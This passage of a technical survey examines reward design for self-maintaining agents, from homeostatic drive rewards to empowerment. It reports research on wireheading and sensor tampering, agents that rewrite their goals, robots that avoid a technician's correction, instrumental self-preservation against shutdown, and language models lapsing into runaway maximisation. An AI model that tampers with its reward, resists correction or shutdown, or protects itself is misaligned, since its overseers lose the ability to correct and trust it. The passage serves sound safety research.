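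An extra reward can also shift the effective set point. Keramati and Gutkin model overeating this way, adding a bonus T to the reward for each portion of very tasty food, regardless of the animal's need. If the drive is the squared deviation and a portion restores K units, the agent behaves as if its set point were higher by T/(2K). With a set point of 60, portions of 10 units and a bonus of 100, it eats as if its set point were 65. In their simulation, agents with tasty food settled above the set point, while those with ordinary food settled at it. An engineer who adds a small bonus for docking, to help the robot find its charger, risks raising the robot's effective set point in the same way.

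The equivalence between maximising reward and regulation also depends on accurately estimating how each action affects the body. Food takes time to digest, so Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals use taste to predict how much a food will reduce drive, and compute the reward from that prediction. On this account, saccharin is rewarding because animals predict energy from its taste, although it provides none.

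### When dying counts as holding steady

Keramati and Gutkin's proof considers only trajectories that end at the set point. The derivation above doesn't need this assumption for an agent that lives forever, but a robot that dies may die away from the set point. If it dies at step w and the rewards stop, the final drive appears only once in the return, as the term −γ^(w−1)D_w. The robot would have lost exactly the same amount by living on forever with a drive of D_w, so the drive-reduction reward makes dying equivalent to staying permanently at the last deviation.

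This does no harm when the robot dies of a flat battery, because a charge of 0 is 60 units from the set point, further than any charge at which the robot is alive. But the reward can favour death when a lethal state is closer to the set point than a survivable one. Suppose the robot's battery works best at 30°C, fails permanently at 40°C and can run indefinitely at 10°C. The battery is at 30°C, and the robot has to move either to a sunny bank, where the battery will reach 40°C in one step, or to a cold shed, where it will stay at 10°C. The bank gives a return of −10 and the shed −20, so a robot that maximises return will choose the bank and die.

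Living bodies have lopsided limits of this kind. Keramati and Gutkin give 45°C as a body temperature from which an organism cannot recover. This is eight degrees above normal for a human, but people have recovered after cooling by much more than that.

The problem is worse when the cause of death has nothing to do with the regulated variable. Suppose the battery robot stands at the edge of a cliff with a charge of exactly 60. If it jumps, its last drive and its return are both 0. If it lives, its charge has to change at every step, and the policy "recharge at 55 or below, otherwise gather" has a return of about −2.6 at γ = 0.9. The robot gets a higher return by jumping, because its charge stays at 60 after it is destroyed and there are no further deviations to penalise.

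### Repairing the drive

Making the drive steeper, with a larger n, does not solve the sunny bank problem. Squaring the deviations turns 10 and 20 into 100 and 400, so the fatal choice looks even better than before. A steeper drive does make the agent more averse to risk. If one charger always leaves the robot 4 units off its set point, and another leaves it exactly right nine times in ten but 40 units off the tenth time, the average deviation is 4 for both. The average squared deviation is 16 for the first and 160 for the second, so the agent prefers the first. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could feed in either of two compartments with equal average payoffs, and it learned to prefer the less variable one. They suggest that organisms avoid the risky option because severe deviations might kill them. Their simulated agent could not die, so the experiment directly supports an aversion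 to large deviations, but only indirectly an aversion to death.

A better way to fix the sunny bank problem is to measure each deviation as a fraction of the distance to the lethal limit on that side. If the battery also fails at 0°C, then 40°C deviates by 10 degrees out of a possible 10, which gives a drive of 1. The shed, at 10°C, deviates by 20 degrees out of a possible 30, which gives a drive of 0.67, so the robot now prefers the shed.

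This repair doesn't stop the robot from jumping off the cliff, since it can jump with all its variables at their set points. To prevent that, the designer needs the death penalty from the previous section or, equivalently, a high drive for the dead state. The penalty can be finite here. If it exceeds the largest drive the robot can have while alive, immediate death is worse than any life. But a discount shrinks the penalty for a distant death, just as it did with the survival rewards. Suppose dying leaves a drive of 25 in the original units, and the sunny bank keeps the battery at a perfect 30°C for 29 steps before destroying it on the thirtieth. At γ = 0.9, the discounted drive adds up to about 1.2 on the bank and still 20 in the shed, so the robot again chooses the bank, even though it will die there.

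A designer may also want to leave some deviations unpenalised. If any charge from 50 to 70 is equally good, the drive can be 0 inside that band and equal the distance to the nearer edge outside it. The robot whose charge moves between 55 and 64 then gets a perfect score, but so does a robot that has jumped off the cliff with its charge at 60, so a band needs the penalty for death as much as a set point does.

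### Degrees, units of charge and the exponents

A drive with several variables adds quantities of different kinds. In the basic formula, a deviation of one degree counts as much as one unit of charge, so the relative weights change if the designer switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Dividing each deviation by the distance from the target to the lethal limit removes this dependence on units. It also lets us answer the earlier question of whether being five degrees too hot is worse than being ten units short of charge. If the limits are 10 degrees and 60 units from their targets, overheating is worse, because it takes the agent halfway to death and the charge shortfall takes it a sixth of the way.

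The exponents still determine how the fractions combine. Juechems and Summerfield observe that as the exponents grow, the distance depends more and more on a single dimension, the one with the greatest need. This affects whether a dead robot can have a lower drive than a living one:

| Condition | n = m = 1 (sum) | n = m = 2 (straight-line distance) | n = m, very large (largest deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
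| Alive, 0.8 of the way to both limits | 1.6 | 1.13 | 0.8 |
| Dead, at the temperature limit with a perfect charge | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If each variable has its own separate limits, the largest single deviation is the only measure that always scores fatal states as worse than survivable ones. But a robot rewarded only for reducing its largest deviation gets no reward for recharging while overheating is its worst problem, even when a charger is within reach and nothing can cool it.

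Straight-line distance has a milder version of the same defect. A robot that is 3 units off in one variable and on target in the other has a drive of 3. If the other variable is already 4 units off, the same 3-unit deviation raises the drive only from 4 to 5. Keramati and Gutkin count this as a strength, because hungry animals lose interest in other needs. An engineer has less reason to want this effect if either deviation can make the robot fail.

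Keramati and Gutkin suggest one principled way to choose the weights. They treat the drive as "surprise", the negative logarithm of the probability of finding the organism in a given state, so rarer deviations count for more. But a rare state is not necessarily dangerous. Weights based on survival probabilities would avoid this problem, but they would turn regulation back into a form of survival.

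Many designers choose the numbers in the reward themselves. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) defines a motivational signal that adds an energy deficit to a measure of time pressure, each with its own coefficient. The coefficients set how much lateness is as bad as a low battery, which depends on what the designer wants from the machine and can't be derived from a lethal limit.

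By contrast, the reward doesn't need an extra weight for scarce resources. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) leaves out the priority coefficients that an earlier model gave to hard-to-reach resources. An agent that learns where things are can work out that water is far away and set off earlier.

### Agents that regulate themselves

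Like the hazard-based rewards, drive reduction gives the agent feedback while it is still alive. Keramati and Gutkin tested whether this is enough to keep a learner away from extremes. Their agent started 30 units from its set point with no prior knowledge and could move one unit up or down at each trial. A long run in one direction is unlikely at first, and each punishment for moving outwards from a state makes the agent less likely to move outwards from that state again. One agent never went beyond 40 units in a million trials. Among 100,000 agents that each ran for 1,500 trials, the largest deviation was 61 units.

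They conclude that animals could learn to avoid fatal states without ever visiting them. However, the simulation had no fatal states, and if 60 had been the fatal limit, at least one of the agents would have died. The bounded behaviour also appeared when they set the discount factor to 1, where the return doesn't favour the set point. The behaviour must therefore be partly due to the way the agent learned, one small step at a time, and may not carry over to a robot that can fall off a cliff in a single move.

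In that simulation, as in the original theory, the body stays as it is unless the agent acts, so an agent that has reached its set point can rest there for ever. The agent of Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues has a body that runs down by itself. Time is continuous, and the reward is the rate at which the drive falls. With V for the value of a policy, D for the current drive and J for the discounted total of the drive from now on, they derive

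V = D + ln(γ) · J

Since ln(γ) is negative when γ is below 1, a higher value again means less deviation. For γ = 0.9, ln(γ) is −0.105, close to the −0.1 in the version with separate steps.

The agent moves in a closed two-dimensional space with four resources at fixed places. Muscle fatigue stops it first from running and then from walking, and past a certain level of sleep fatigue it can only sleep. It knows its drive from the start but has to learn how its body and surroundings respond, using one neural network to predict the next state and another to estimate J. After training, when the agent was short of one resource, its estimated future deviation was lowest near that resource. This is evidence that the agent had learned where to go, though the paper reports no survival times or comparison with another reward.

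A later version, *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024), used two resources with set points of 1 and 2, and ran the agent for between 6,000 and 14,000 iterations. While the agent was exploring early on, its levels of both resources fell below zero. After about 3,000 iterations neither fell below 1 again, and by 8,000 the agent was approaching both set points. The paper describes the negative levels as a "shock state", but the run continued. If running out of a resource had been fatal, the agent would have died before it learned to replenish it, so the experiment demonstrates regulation only in an agent that cannot die.

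Yoshida and colleagues list other agents that learn from camera images or control continuous movements, and report that the framework has worked on a physical robot. They describe these agents as having no reward defined outside the body. But someone still has to choose the variables, exponents and set points, unless these come from a process other than design.

### A drive that includes another agent's body

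Nothing in the formula requires the variables to belong to the agent that acts. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, exploited this by giving one agent the drive

D = D_self + 0.5 · D_partner

The simplest experiment is modelled on capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh. Each of two agents has either high or low energy. High energy turns low with a probability of 0.1 per step, and only food restores it. At each step, one agent, the possessor, chooses whether to eat the food or pass it to its partner. The partner cannot act. The simulation restarts if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

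A possessor with an ordinary drive almost never passed food, whether or not it could observe its partner's energy. A possessor with the coupled drive passed food often and indiscriminately if it could not observe its partner's energy. If it could, it passed food more selectively, when its partner's energy was low.

A second experiment put the two at opposite ends of a row of five positions, with the food at the possessor's end. Energy had a set point of 0, fell by 0.003 per step and rose by 0.1 with each meal, and the run ended if either agent left the range from −1 to 1. The possessor also had to infer its partner's energy from an outward expression, using a decoder that it had trained on its own expressions. Averaged over 20 trials, the runs lasted as follows:

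| Possessor | Steps until the end of the run |
|---|---|
| Observes the partner, ordinary drive | 342 to 356 |
| Coupled drive only | 2,147 |
| Coupled drive and observation | 2,625 to 2,812 |

An unfed partner that starts at its set point reaches −1 after about 333 steps, so the possessor with the ordinary drive seems to have done little or nothing for it. Yoshida and Man conclude that helping requires the partner's distress to affect the agent's own well-being. Their choice of reward may explain part of this result. The possessor's run ended when its partner died, but under a drive-reduction reward a well-fed agent loses nothing when its run ends. With a reward of 1 for every step, a purely selfish possessor would have had a reason to keep its partner alive.

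The coupled agents also show that there is little mathematical difference between regulating oneself and regulating another agent. The possessor treats its partner's energy as a second essential variable with half the weight of its own. If the designer raised that weight to 2, the same algorithm would produce an agent that put its partner first, and if the designer removed D_self, it would produce one that regulated only its partner's energy.

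### Language models with a target to keep

All these agents learned from their drive. A language model can instead be given a bounded target in words. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether models keep to such a target over many steps. In some tasks, the model must hold one or more variables near a target, where too much is as undesirable as too little. After each action, the model reads the current values and a reward that rises up to the target and falls beyond it. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an online account of the same research, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that they wanted to know whether the runaway maximisation people have long feared from reinforcement learning also occurs in language models.

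In some runs, the models managed the task for a while and then began increasing a single quantity without limit. These lapses followed recognisable patterns and occurred well before the models' context windows were full, so running out of context is an unlikely cause.

The reward in these tests was correct, but the models departed from it. The results are therefore evidence about whether an agent that can read a reward for a bounded goal will keep pursuing it, not about whether such a goal is hard to write as a reward. Unlike the simulated agents, the models had not been trained on these rewards, and newer models may do better. The failures came after a period of success, so a short trial would have missed them.

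## Protecting the goal when the agent can alter its sensors, reward or code

Even with a good reward for regulation, a robot that can alter its gauge may run out of charge. Suppose the reward at each step is minus the distance of the gauge reading from 60. No policy that leaves the gauge alone can score 0 at every step, because the charge never stays at 60 for more than one step. But a robot that can reach its own wiring can make the gauge read 60 whatever the charge is. The reward is then 0 at every step, the highest possible, and the robot no longer has any reason to recharge. If it does this at a charge of 60 and goes on gathering, it runs out of charge 60 steps later, though a gauge with its own small cell would still read 60.

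The rewards considered so far assume that preserving the gauge reading, the body or the goal also preserves the other two. This may not hold if the robot can alter itself. It could rewire the gauge to preserve the reading without protecting its body. It could protect its body by changing its set point to 100 and never leaving the charger, but it would then have abandoned its original goal. It could also preserve its goal by sending its program to a new body before a flood, leaving the old one behind.

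Researchers call tampering of the first kind *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated the pleasure centres of their brains through electrodes instead of looking for food. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines it as manipulating the measurement of reward. In other kinds of reward hacking, the measurement works as designed but tracks the wrong thing. The robot that jumped off a cliff with its charge at 60 is an example, because its gauge was accurate but the formula did not penalise death. A better formula would solve that problem but not the rewired gauge, because any formula that depends only on the reading gives the highest score to the best reading.

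### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, examine which agents would tamper with their own observations. Their agents are variants of AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run. A *delusion box* between the agent and the world runs a program on each observation before the agent receives it. The agent writes this program as part of its action, so at every step it chooses what to do in the world and how the box will alter the resulting observation. At first the box leaves observations unchanged.

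| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in its observations, from 0 to 1 per step | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined by its observations, as soon as possible | Yes, if that is quicker than reaching the goal in the world |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to produce a predictable sequence |
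| Knowledge-seeking | The number of hypotheses about the world that it can rule out | Not consistently |

The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception because it learns nothing new about the world outside the box from the output of a program it wrote.

The reward-seeking agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and r the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P, since the reward is 1 if the box is real. Not using it is worth at most P · r + (1 − P), which generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The first amount is larger when

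P > 1/(2 − r)

An agent that expects 0.8 without the box will therefore use it by the time it is 83% sure the box exists, and one that expects only 0.5 will use it by the time it is 67% sure.

### When seeking reward amounts to seeking survival

So far, nothing can harm these agents. Ring and Orseau next move the agent's code into the environment, which can read and overwrite it. An idealised computer outside the environment runs whatever code is there. Ring and Orseau also add a *survival agent*, which gets a utility of 1 at each step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. "Survival" here means keeping the code intact, as in Alice's checksum reward, rather than keeping a battery charged.

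The survival agent can be compared with the reward-seeking one in a simple case where only two programs can ever run. One is the agent's original code, and the other is a "simpleton" that takes the same action at every step and makes the box give a reward of 0. The agent knows exactly how its environment works. While the original code is running, the reward-seeking agent's best choice is to set the reward to 1, and if the simpleton replaces it, the reward falls to 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is the original. Since this is also the survival agent's utility, and both agents add it up over the same number of steps, they have the same optimal behaviour.

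So far, the problem has been to find a reward that matches a goal of self-maintenance. Ring and Orseau work in the opposite direction, starting from a reward that may have been meant for chess or for collecting cans and arriving at self-maintenance. Once the agent controls the box, its reward no longer depends on chess or cans, and can fall only if the agent loses the code that operates the box. Unlike a robot that receives 1 per sample, which may accept some danger to collect another, a robot that already receives the maximum reward has nothing to gain from any risk.

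However, the equivalence holds only in some environments. Suppose a third program could keep the reward at 1 while doing nothing else. If it replaced the agent's code, a reward-seeking agent would lose no reward, but a survival agent would fail at its goal. Ring and Orseau's argument also covers only an agent with full knowledge of its environment. They think it reasonable to expect a learning agent to behave similarly, but do not prove it.

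The zero point matters here too, because the simpleton receives the lowest possible reward. When the battery robot rewires its gauge, it gets 0 per step, the same as after death, so it doesn't recharge. If the designer adds 1 to the reward for every step the robot is alive, it still rewires the gauge but also recharges. Martin and colleagues connect this effect of the zero point to the problem of agents that resist shutdown.

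After rewiring its gauge, the robot would also have to recharge without a working one. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent can alter its reward and still observe everything else, including the true reward. The battery robot has only one gauge, so it would have to estimate its charge by counting the steps since it last recharged, and a leak would make that estimate wrong. Tampering with a sensor is therefore less attractive when the agent relies on the same sensor that its reward function uses.

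*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues for a broader version of Ring and Orseau's conclusion. An agent that maximises all its future reward would have to stop people from switching it off or undoing its tampering, so the possibility of tampering later would give it a strong goal of self-preservation. The argument is theoretical and concerns ideal reward maximisers. The self-preservation it describes is instrumental, meaning that the agent would protect whatever keeps the reward coming, which might be a server and its power supply. A robot meant to keep its charge near 60 would then only keep it above 0.

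Even an agent whose explicit goal is survival may learn too little to survive well. Ring and Orseau describe an environment in which a certain action deletes the agent's code for one step, after which the code returns. Once the survival agent considers such an environment likely enough, it never tries that action again, so it never finds out if the action becomes safe or even useful.

### Keeping a goal worth 5 or adopting one worth 10

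The delusion box changes what the agent observes but leaves its goal alone. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study agents that can change the goal itself. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also the policy or utility function that it will use next. The paper distinguishes three kinds of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that time.
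- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will continue whatever it does to itself.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but takes into account how it would act after the modification.

Suppose the battery robot has a charge of 52 and a discount factor of 0.9. Its present goal gives 0.5 for each step that ends with the charge between 50 and 70. The robot can keep its charge in that range forever, which is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9), or 5. It could instead adopt a trivial goal that gives 1 at every step whatever happens, which is worth 10 under the new goal. The robot would then have no reason to recharge. If it stood still, its charge would fall to 51, then 50, then below the range, so the rest of its life would be worth 0.5 + 0.45, or 0.95, under the original goal.

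| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of adopting the trivial goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Adopt |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.95 | Keep |

In this framework utilities lie between 0 and 1, so no goal can score more than 1 at any step, and a hedonistic agent can never do better than to adopt the trivial goal. If the trivial goal gives utility only while the robot is running, the robot might stay on the charger for ever. It would be safe, but its charge would pass through 61 and 70 before leaving the band, so its present goal would again score only 0.95. Everitt and colleagues consider this kind of survival agent the worst outcome, because it could be hard to stop. In milder cases, the agent doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down.

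The ignorant agent has no incentive to change its goal, but it can do so by accident. It gives the same value to an action that leaves its program alone and one that ruins it, as long as both have the same immediate effect on the world.

A realistic agent values a modification by what the modified agent will go on to achieve. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for such an agent makes only harmless modifications, meaning that each later policy chooses actions as good, by the original utility function, as those the first policy would have chosen. If the modified agent would act worse after some possible next observation, the modification has a lower value, so an optimal policy does not choose it. The same reasoning applies at each later step. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences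 of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function. This result makes precise Omohundro's 2008 argument that agents will protect their goals because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the agent still pursue it.

The theorem covers only the situations that the agent's actions lead to, so a modified program may still act badly in situations the agent never reaches. It also doesn't imply that the agent will preserve its code. A realistic robot would accept the technician's look-up table, because the table produces the same actions as the original program. The robot might also install a faster program on its own initiative. It keeps pursuing its goal, but self-production requires more than that. A designer could add a penalty for replacing the program, but the theorem would no longer apply, because it assumes that utility doesn't depend on modifications.

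### Does a reward learner have a goal to preserve?

One might object that a reinforcement learner maximises a number, however that number is computed. If someone replaces its reward function, it will receive the output of the new one. It should therefore prefer a function that always returns the largest number the computer can store. On this view, expecting a reward learner to protect its reward function confuses the number with what the number was supposed to measure.

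The objection is right about hedonistic agents. But a realistic agent maximises the value that its present utility function assigns to the future it predicts. It may predict that its modified self would record a score of 10, but that score doesn't enter its calculation, because its present utility function assigns that future a value of 0.95. So whether an agent that maximises a sum preserves its goal depends on which utility function supplies the terms.

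Sutton's phrase "a received scalar signal" could mean whatever signal the agent will receive, including the output of an altered reward function. On that reading, maximising the signal is hedonistic. But in the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, the reward is a fixed function of what happens, and no action in the environment can change that function. A robot that alters its reward program therefore does not refute the theorem, but it does show that the signal in the machine can stop matching the reward the designer wrote.

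*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a test for whether a goal gives an agent an incentive to replace that goal. The test caps the value of the future after a change of goal at its value without the change, then checks whether the set of best actions stays the same. For the hedonistic robot, the cap lowers the 10 to 5, so keeping the goal becomes as good as replacing it. This changes the set of best actions, which means the robot had an incentive to tamper. For the realistic robot, the 0.95 is already below the cap, so the set stays the same.

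*Reward is not the optimization target*, an online essay, questions whether a trained agent maximises reward, as the objection and the reply both assume. The essay concerns training methods that use reward to make certain actions more likely in certain situations. A robot rewarded for a charge near 60 might learn to seek chargers without ever representing the reward. If it later understood that rewiring its gauge would stop it from going to the charger, it would have a reason to leave the gauge alone.

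The essay accepts that AIXI would tamper with its reward, but denies that real trained systems resemble AIXI. That denial is plausible for a robot that learns about its wiring only after it has learned to recharge. It is less reassuring if the robot happens to pull a wire that triggers reward early in training, because the reward would make it more likely to pull the wire again. The essay proposes keeping the means of tampering out of reach until the agent can predict what tampering would do. If the essay is right, training an agent on a reward that matches self-maintenance does not guarantee that the agent will have that goal.

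### Small errors and unwanted goals

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that they always choose the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider agents that may choose any action whose value is within some small amount ε of the best. Suppose a modification will cause a loss of L from step t onward. Because of the discount, it lowers the agent's present value by only γᵗ⁻¹L, and the agent may accept it if this is no more than ε. The loss at step t can therefore be as large as

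min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the agent could lose everything of value to its original goal by step 67. With γ = 0.99, this could happen by step 918. Discounting shrinks the loss from abandoning the goal, just as it shrank the penalty for a distant death.

These figures are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues also show that an agent with slightly wrong beliefs, a slightly wrong utility function or the wrong discount factor loses no more than it would without the ability to self-modify, provided that it always chooses what seems best. Its errors don't build on each other because it judges every modification by the same nearly correct standard.

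An agent can also preserve its goal but lose its ability to learn. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that modifications that improve an agent's expected performance can damage the conditions it needs to learn in future. For example, the robot might save power by deleting the routine that estimates how worn its battery is. If it didn't foresee how quickly the battery would age, it will do better for a while and then misjudge when to recharge. Everitt and colleagues say that a realistic agent may also turn itself into one that never explores, because exploration usually lowers expected utility.

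Protecting a goal also causes problems if the designer got the goal wrong. If the set point is 90 by mistake, a realistic robot will avoid the technician who has come to change it to 60. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this in a grid world where the agent is meant to collect diamonds, but its reward function initially favours rocks. Passing the user corrects the function, and the agent can also alter it by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary reward maximiser alters the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. A realistic agent avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks.

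A third design judges the future by its current reward function, but plans as if that function would also choose all its later actions. It resembles the ignorant agent and has no incentive to avoid the user or step on the tiles. It passes the user and ends up collecting diamonds. However, it also has no incentive to protect its reward function from accidents. That may be acceptable for a robot that only has to keep itself charged, since the technician can repair the function, but not for one that is supposed to maintain its own goal.

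### Basing the reward on a model of the world

Protecting an agent's goal doesn't stop the agent from tampering with its sensors. A realistic robot whose goal is a gauge reading of 60 will preserve that goal and still rewire the gauge to achieve it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes making utility depend on the agent's learned model of the world instead of directly on its observations.

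The battery robot's model might include a charge that falls by one unit per step and that the gauge normally shows. The designer bases the reward on the charge that the model infers. Suppose the robot rewires the gauge at a charge of 60 and then gathers for 30 steps. The gauge still reads 60, but a model that accounts for the rewiring infers a charge of 30, so the reward is −30 instead of 0. The robot can predict this before rewiring the gauge, so it has nothing to gain from doing so and would lose a useful source of information.

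In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues compare a reward based on the inferred charge with one that depends on the entire history. If some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, there is always a history-based reward that makes tampering with sensors pointless. The agent receives this reward only for as long as it has followed that policy. A gauge that the robot can rewire is therefore no counterexample to the reward hypothesis, because the rewiring is an action and appears in the history. But a designer who knew the policy could simply program it. A history-based reward can express anything that a reward based on the inferred charge can, since the model summarises the history. The advantage of using the inferred charge is that the designer can specify the result and leave the robot to find a way of achieving it.

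Hibbard's proposal still depends on the evidence that reaches the model. If the gauge has read ten units too high since it was made, the robot may hold its true charge at 50 while its model estimates the charge at 60. It will receive the highest reward for doing so unless some other observation reveals the error.

The reward function must also match the way the model represents beliefs. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a model that represents confidence in two states as a pair of numbers, (0.9, 0.1). Another model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose the states are "battery sound" and "battery failing", and the reward is the first number. If further training reverses the order, the robot will receive more reward the surer it is that its battery is failing. A robot that foresaw this might resist improvements to its model to protect its goal. The third design from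 the grid world has no such incentive if it also plans as if its current model will stay in place, but then it does nothing to prevent a harmful change.

A model-based reward does not stop the robot from editing the reward function. If a hedonistic robot infers that its charge is 30, it could change its set point to 30 and receive the highest reward without recharging. A history-based reward has the same weakness, because the old function cannot penalise anything once it has been replaced. The designer therefore needs to combine Hibbard's proposal with an agent that judges the future by its current reward function.

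Everitt and colleagues show that such a combination can remove the incentive to tamper with either the sensors or the reward function, but only if the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world solely through the agent's actions. A robot in a workshop may not meet this condition. Suppose a technician inspects the robots' code every week and scraps any robot whose set point is not 60. A robot with a set point of 70 could survive by changing it to 60 before the inspection, and its present goal gives it a reason to do so if survival matters enough to that goal.

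## Self-maintenance without a written reward function

Every robot discussed so far has had a reward function that somebody wrote, and most of the difficulty lay in choosing its numbers or protecting them. Some researchers believe that an agent can maintain itself without one. A designer might supply only a formula and let the environment determine its values, or supply only conditions under which some controllers last longer than others. Other theorists argue that a genuine agent must produce both itself and its goals. Such agents might run without a written reward function, but some reward function could still rank their policies correctly. Even if no engineer decides what counts as success for them, something else must determine it.

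### Counting the states an agent can reach

*Empowerment* measures how much an agent's choice of actions can affect its future. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, defines the empowerment of a state s as the capacity of the channel from the agent's action A to the next state S′:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here I is the mutual information, the number of bits that the action and the next state reveal about each other. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which the agent could choose its actions. Engineers use the same formula to calculate how much information a noisy telephone line can carry. The mutual information has two parts:

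I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

H is entropy, which is high when many outcomes are about equally likely. The first term measures the variety of possible next states, and the second subtracts the part of that variety that the agent's action doesn't determine.

If nothing happens by chance, the second term is zero and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. In Belikov's example, an agent in the middle of a small grid can move to four cells, so its empowerment is 2 bits. The calculation also works for sequences of actions. A robot that can reach 16 states has an empowerment of 4 bits. If a storm will carry the robot to one of 16 places at random whatever it does, its empowerment is 0. A dead robot's empowerment is also 0, because every action leaves it in the same state.

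Empowerment is therefore connected with survival. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) recommends it for problems where the aim is to keep a system "alive" as long as possible, such as balancing a pole. A controller can tip an upright pole either way but can do little with one lying flat, so a controller that seeks empowerment will hold the pole up without being rewarded for it. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents with more empowerment should, on average, be better able to avoid death.

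In the battery robot's world, the connection is weaker than this suggests. Suppose the robot looks three steps ahead. From a charge of 50, it can end at 47, 57, 67 or 77, depending on how often it recharges. From a charge of 1, it can end at 8, 18 or 28 if it recharges first, or at 0, which is death, if it gathers first. Death counts as a reachable state, so the robot can reach four states in both cases, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment. The same is true at every charge from 1 to 100, so using three-step empowerment as a reward in this world just gives the robot 2 for every step it is alive.

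In other cases, empowerment can conflict with survival. Suppose the robot can reach 16 places beside the road, where its hazard is 0.01, and only two in the quiet field, where its hazard is 0.001. Its empowerment is then roughly 4 bits beside the road and 1 bit in the field. Without a discount, its expected total empowerment is 400 bits beside the road and 1,000 in the field, so it chooses the field. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are about 37 and 10, so it chooses the road, even though the hazard there is ten times higher.

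The robot's empowerment also depends on the horizon and on what the designer counts as the later state. Suppose the robot has three units of charge left and is five steps from a charger. It will run out of charge before it gets there, but it can still move for two steps, so its two-step empowerment is positive. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) describes a version of empowerment that measures the effect of actions on the agent's later sensor readings. In that version, the robot's three-step empowerment is zero, because its sensors will be off whatever it does. If the later state includes the robot's position, its three-step empowerment is positive, because its actions still affect where it stops.

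### The same formula in different buildings

Belikov points out that empowerment depends on the state, the available actions and how the environment responds to them, not on the agent's policy. Each state in a fixed environment therefore has a single empowerment value. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) compares empowerment to a value function, and *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) describes using it as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, so that the policy maximises the expected total empowerment along its path. A reward function for this goal therefore exists, and a designer who knew the environment could write it out as a table.

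In practice, an agent usually has to estimate its empowerment. Belikov derives one estimate that rewards the agent with

log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s)

where π is the policy and q is a second model's probability for the action, given the states before and after it. The agent scores well when its actions are varied but leave recognisable effects. On average, this reward never exceeds the true empowerment. It changes as the policy and the second model change, however, so the signal inside the machine is not a fixed function of states, although the quantity it approximates is.

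The printed table would be wrong in another environment. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) values a key by the difference between an agent's empowerment with and without it. Suppose the robot is in a hall from which it can reach 4 rooms without a key and 16 with one. Picking up the key raises its empowerment from 2 bits to 4. In a second building, the lock has rusted shut, so the key adds nothing. Being in the hall with the key is worth 4 bits in the first building and 2 in the second, so a table that lists only rooms and keys cannot be right for both.

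The empowerment formula is right in both buildings, so it is useful in the cases Abel and colleagues identified, where no single reward suits every environment. The designer can restore a single reward by adding the building to the state. This is easy for two buildings, but a reward table covering every building the robot might enter would be so large that the only practical way to describe it would be to give the empowerment formula.

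Guckelsberger and Salge recommend empowerment as a "truly intrinsic value function" for enactive AI, a programme that tries to give artificial agents the kind of autonomy that organisms have. Hamidi and Deacon object that such intrinsic objectives merely replace one human-designed objective with another. The key example gives some support to both views. The robot's designer did not set the key's value, which changed correctly when the lock rusted, but did decide that options are worth having, how far ahead to count them and which movements count as actions.

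### Choosing plans by their gain in empowerment

The most direct challenge to reward is *Reward is not Necessary* (Ringstrom, 2022), which presents a "self-preserving agent" as proof that a flexible system can preserve itself without a reward signal and without maximising reward. The agent has internal states, such as energy, that have their own dynamics. If it fails to carry out the right policies, it can become trapped in an absorbing state.

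For each goal, such as reaching a charger, the agent computes a policy and predicts the state and time at which the policy will finish, given the state and time at which it starts. The agent uses this prediction to forecast its internal states, and compares its empowerment after the policy with its empowerment now. Ringstrom calls the change *valence*. The agent chooses the sequence of policies with the greatest gain in empowerment.

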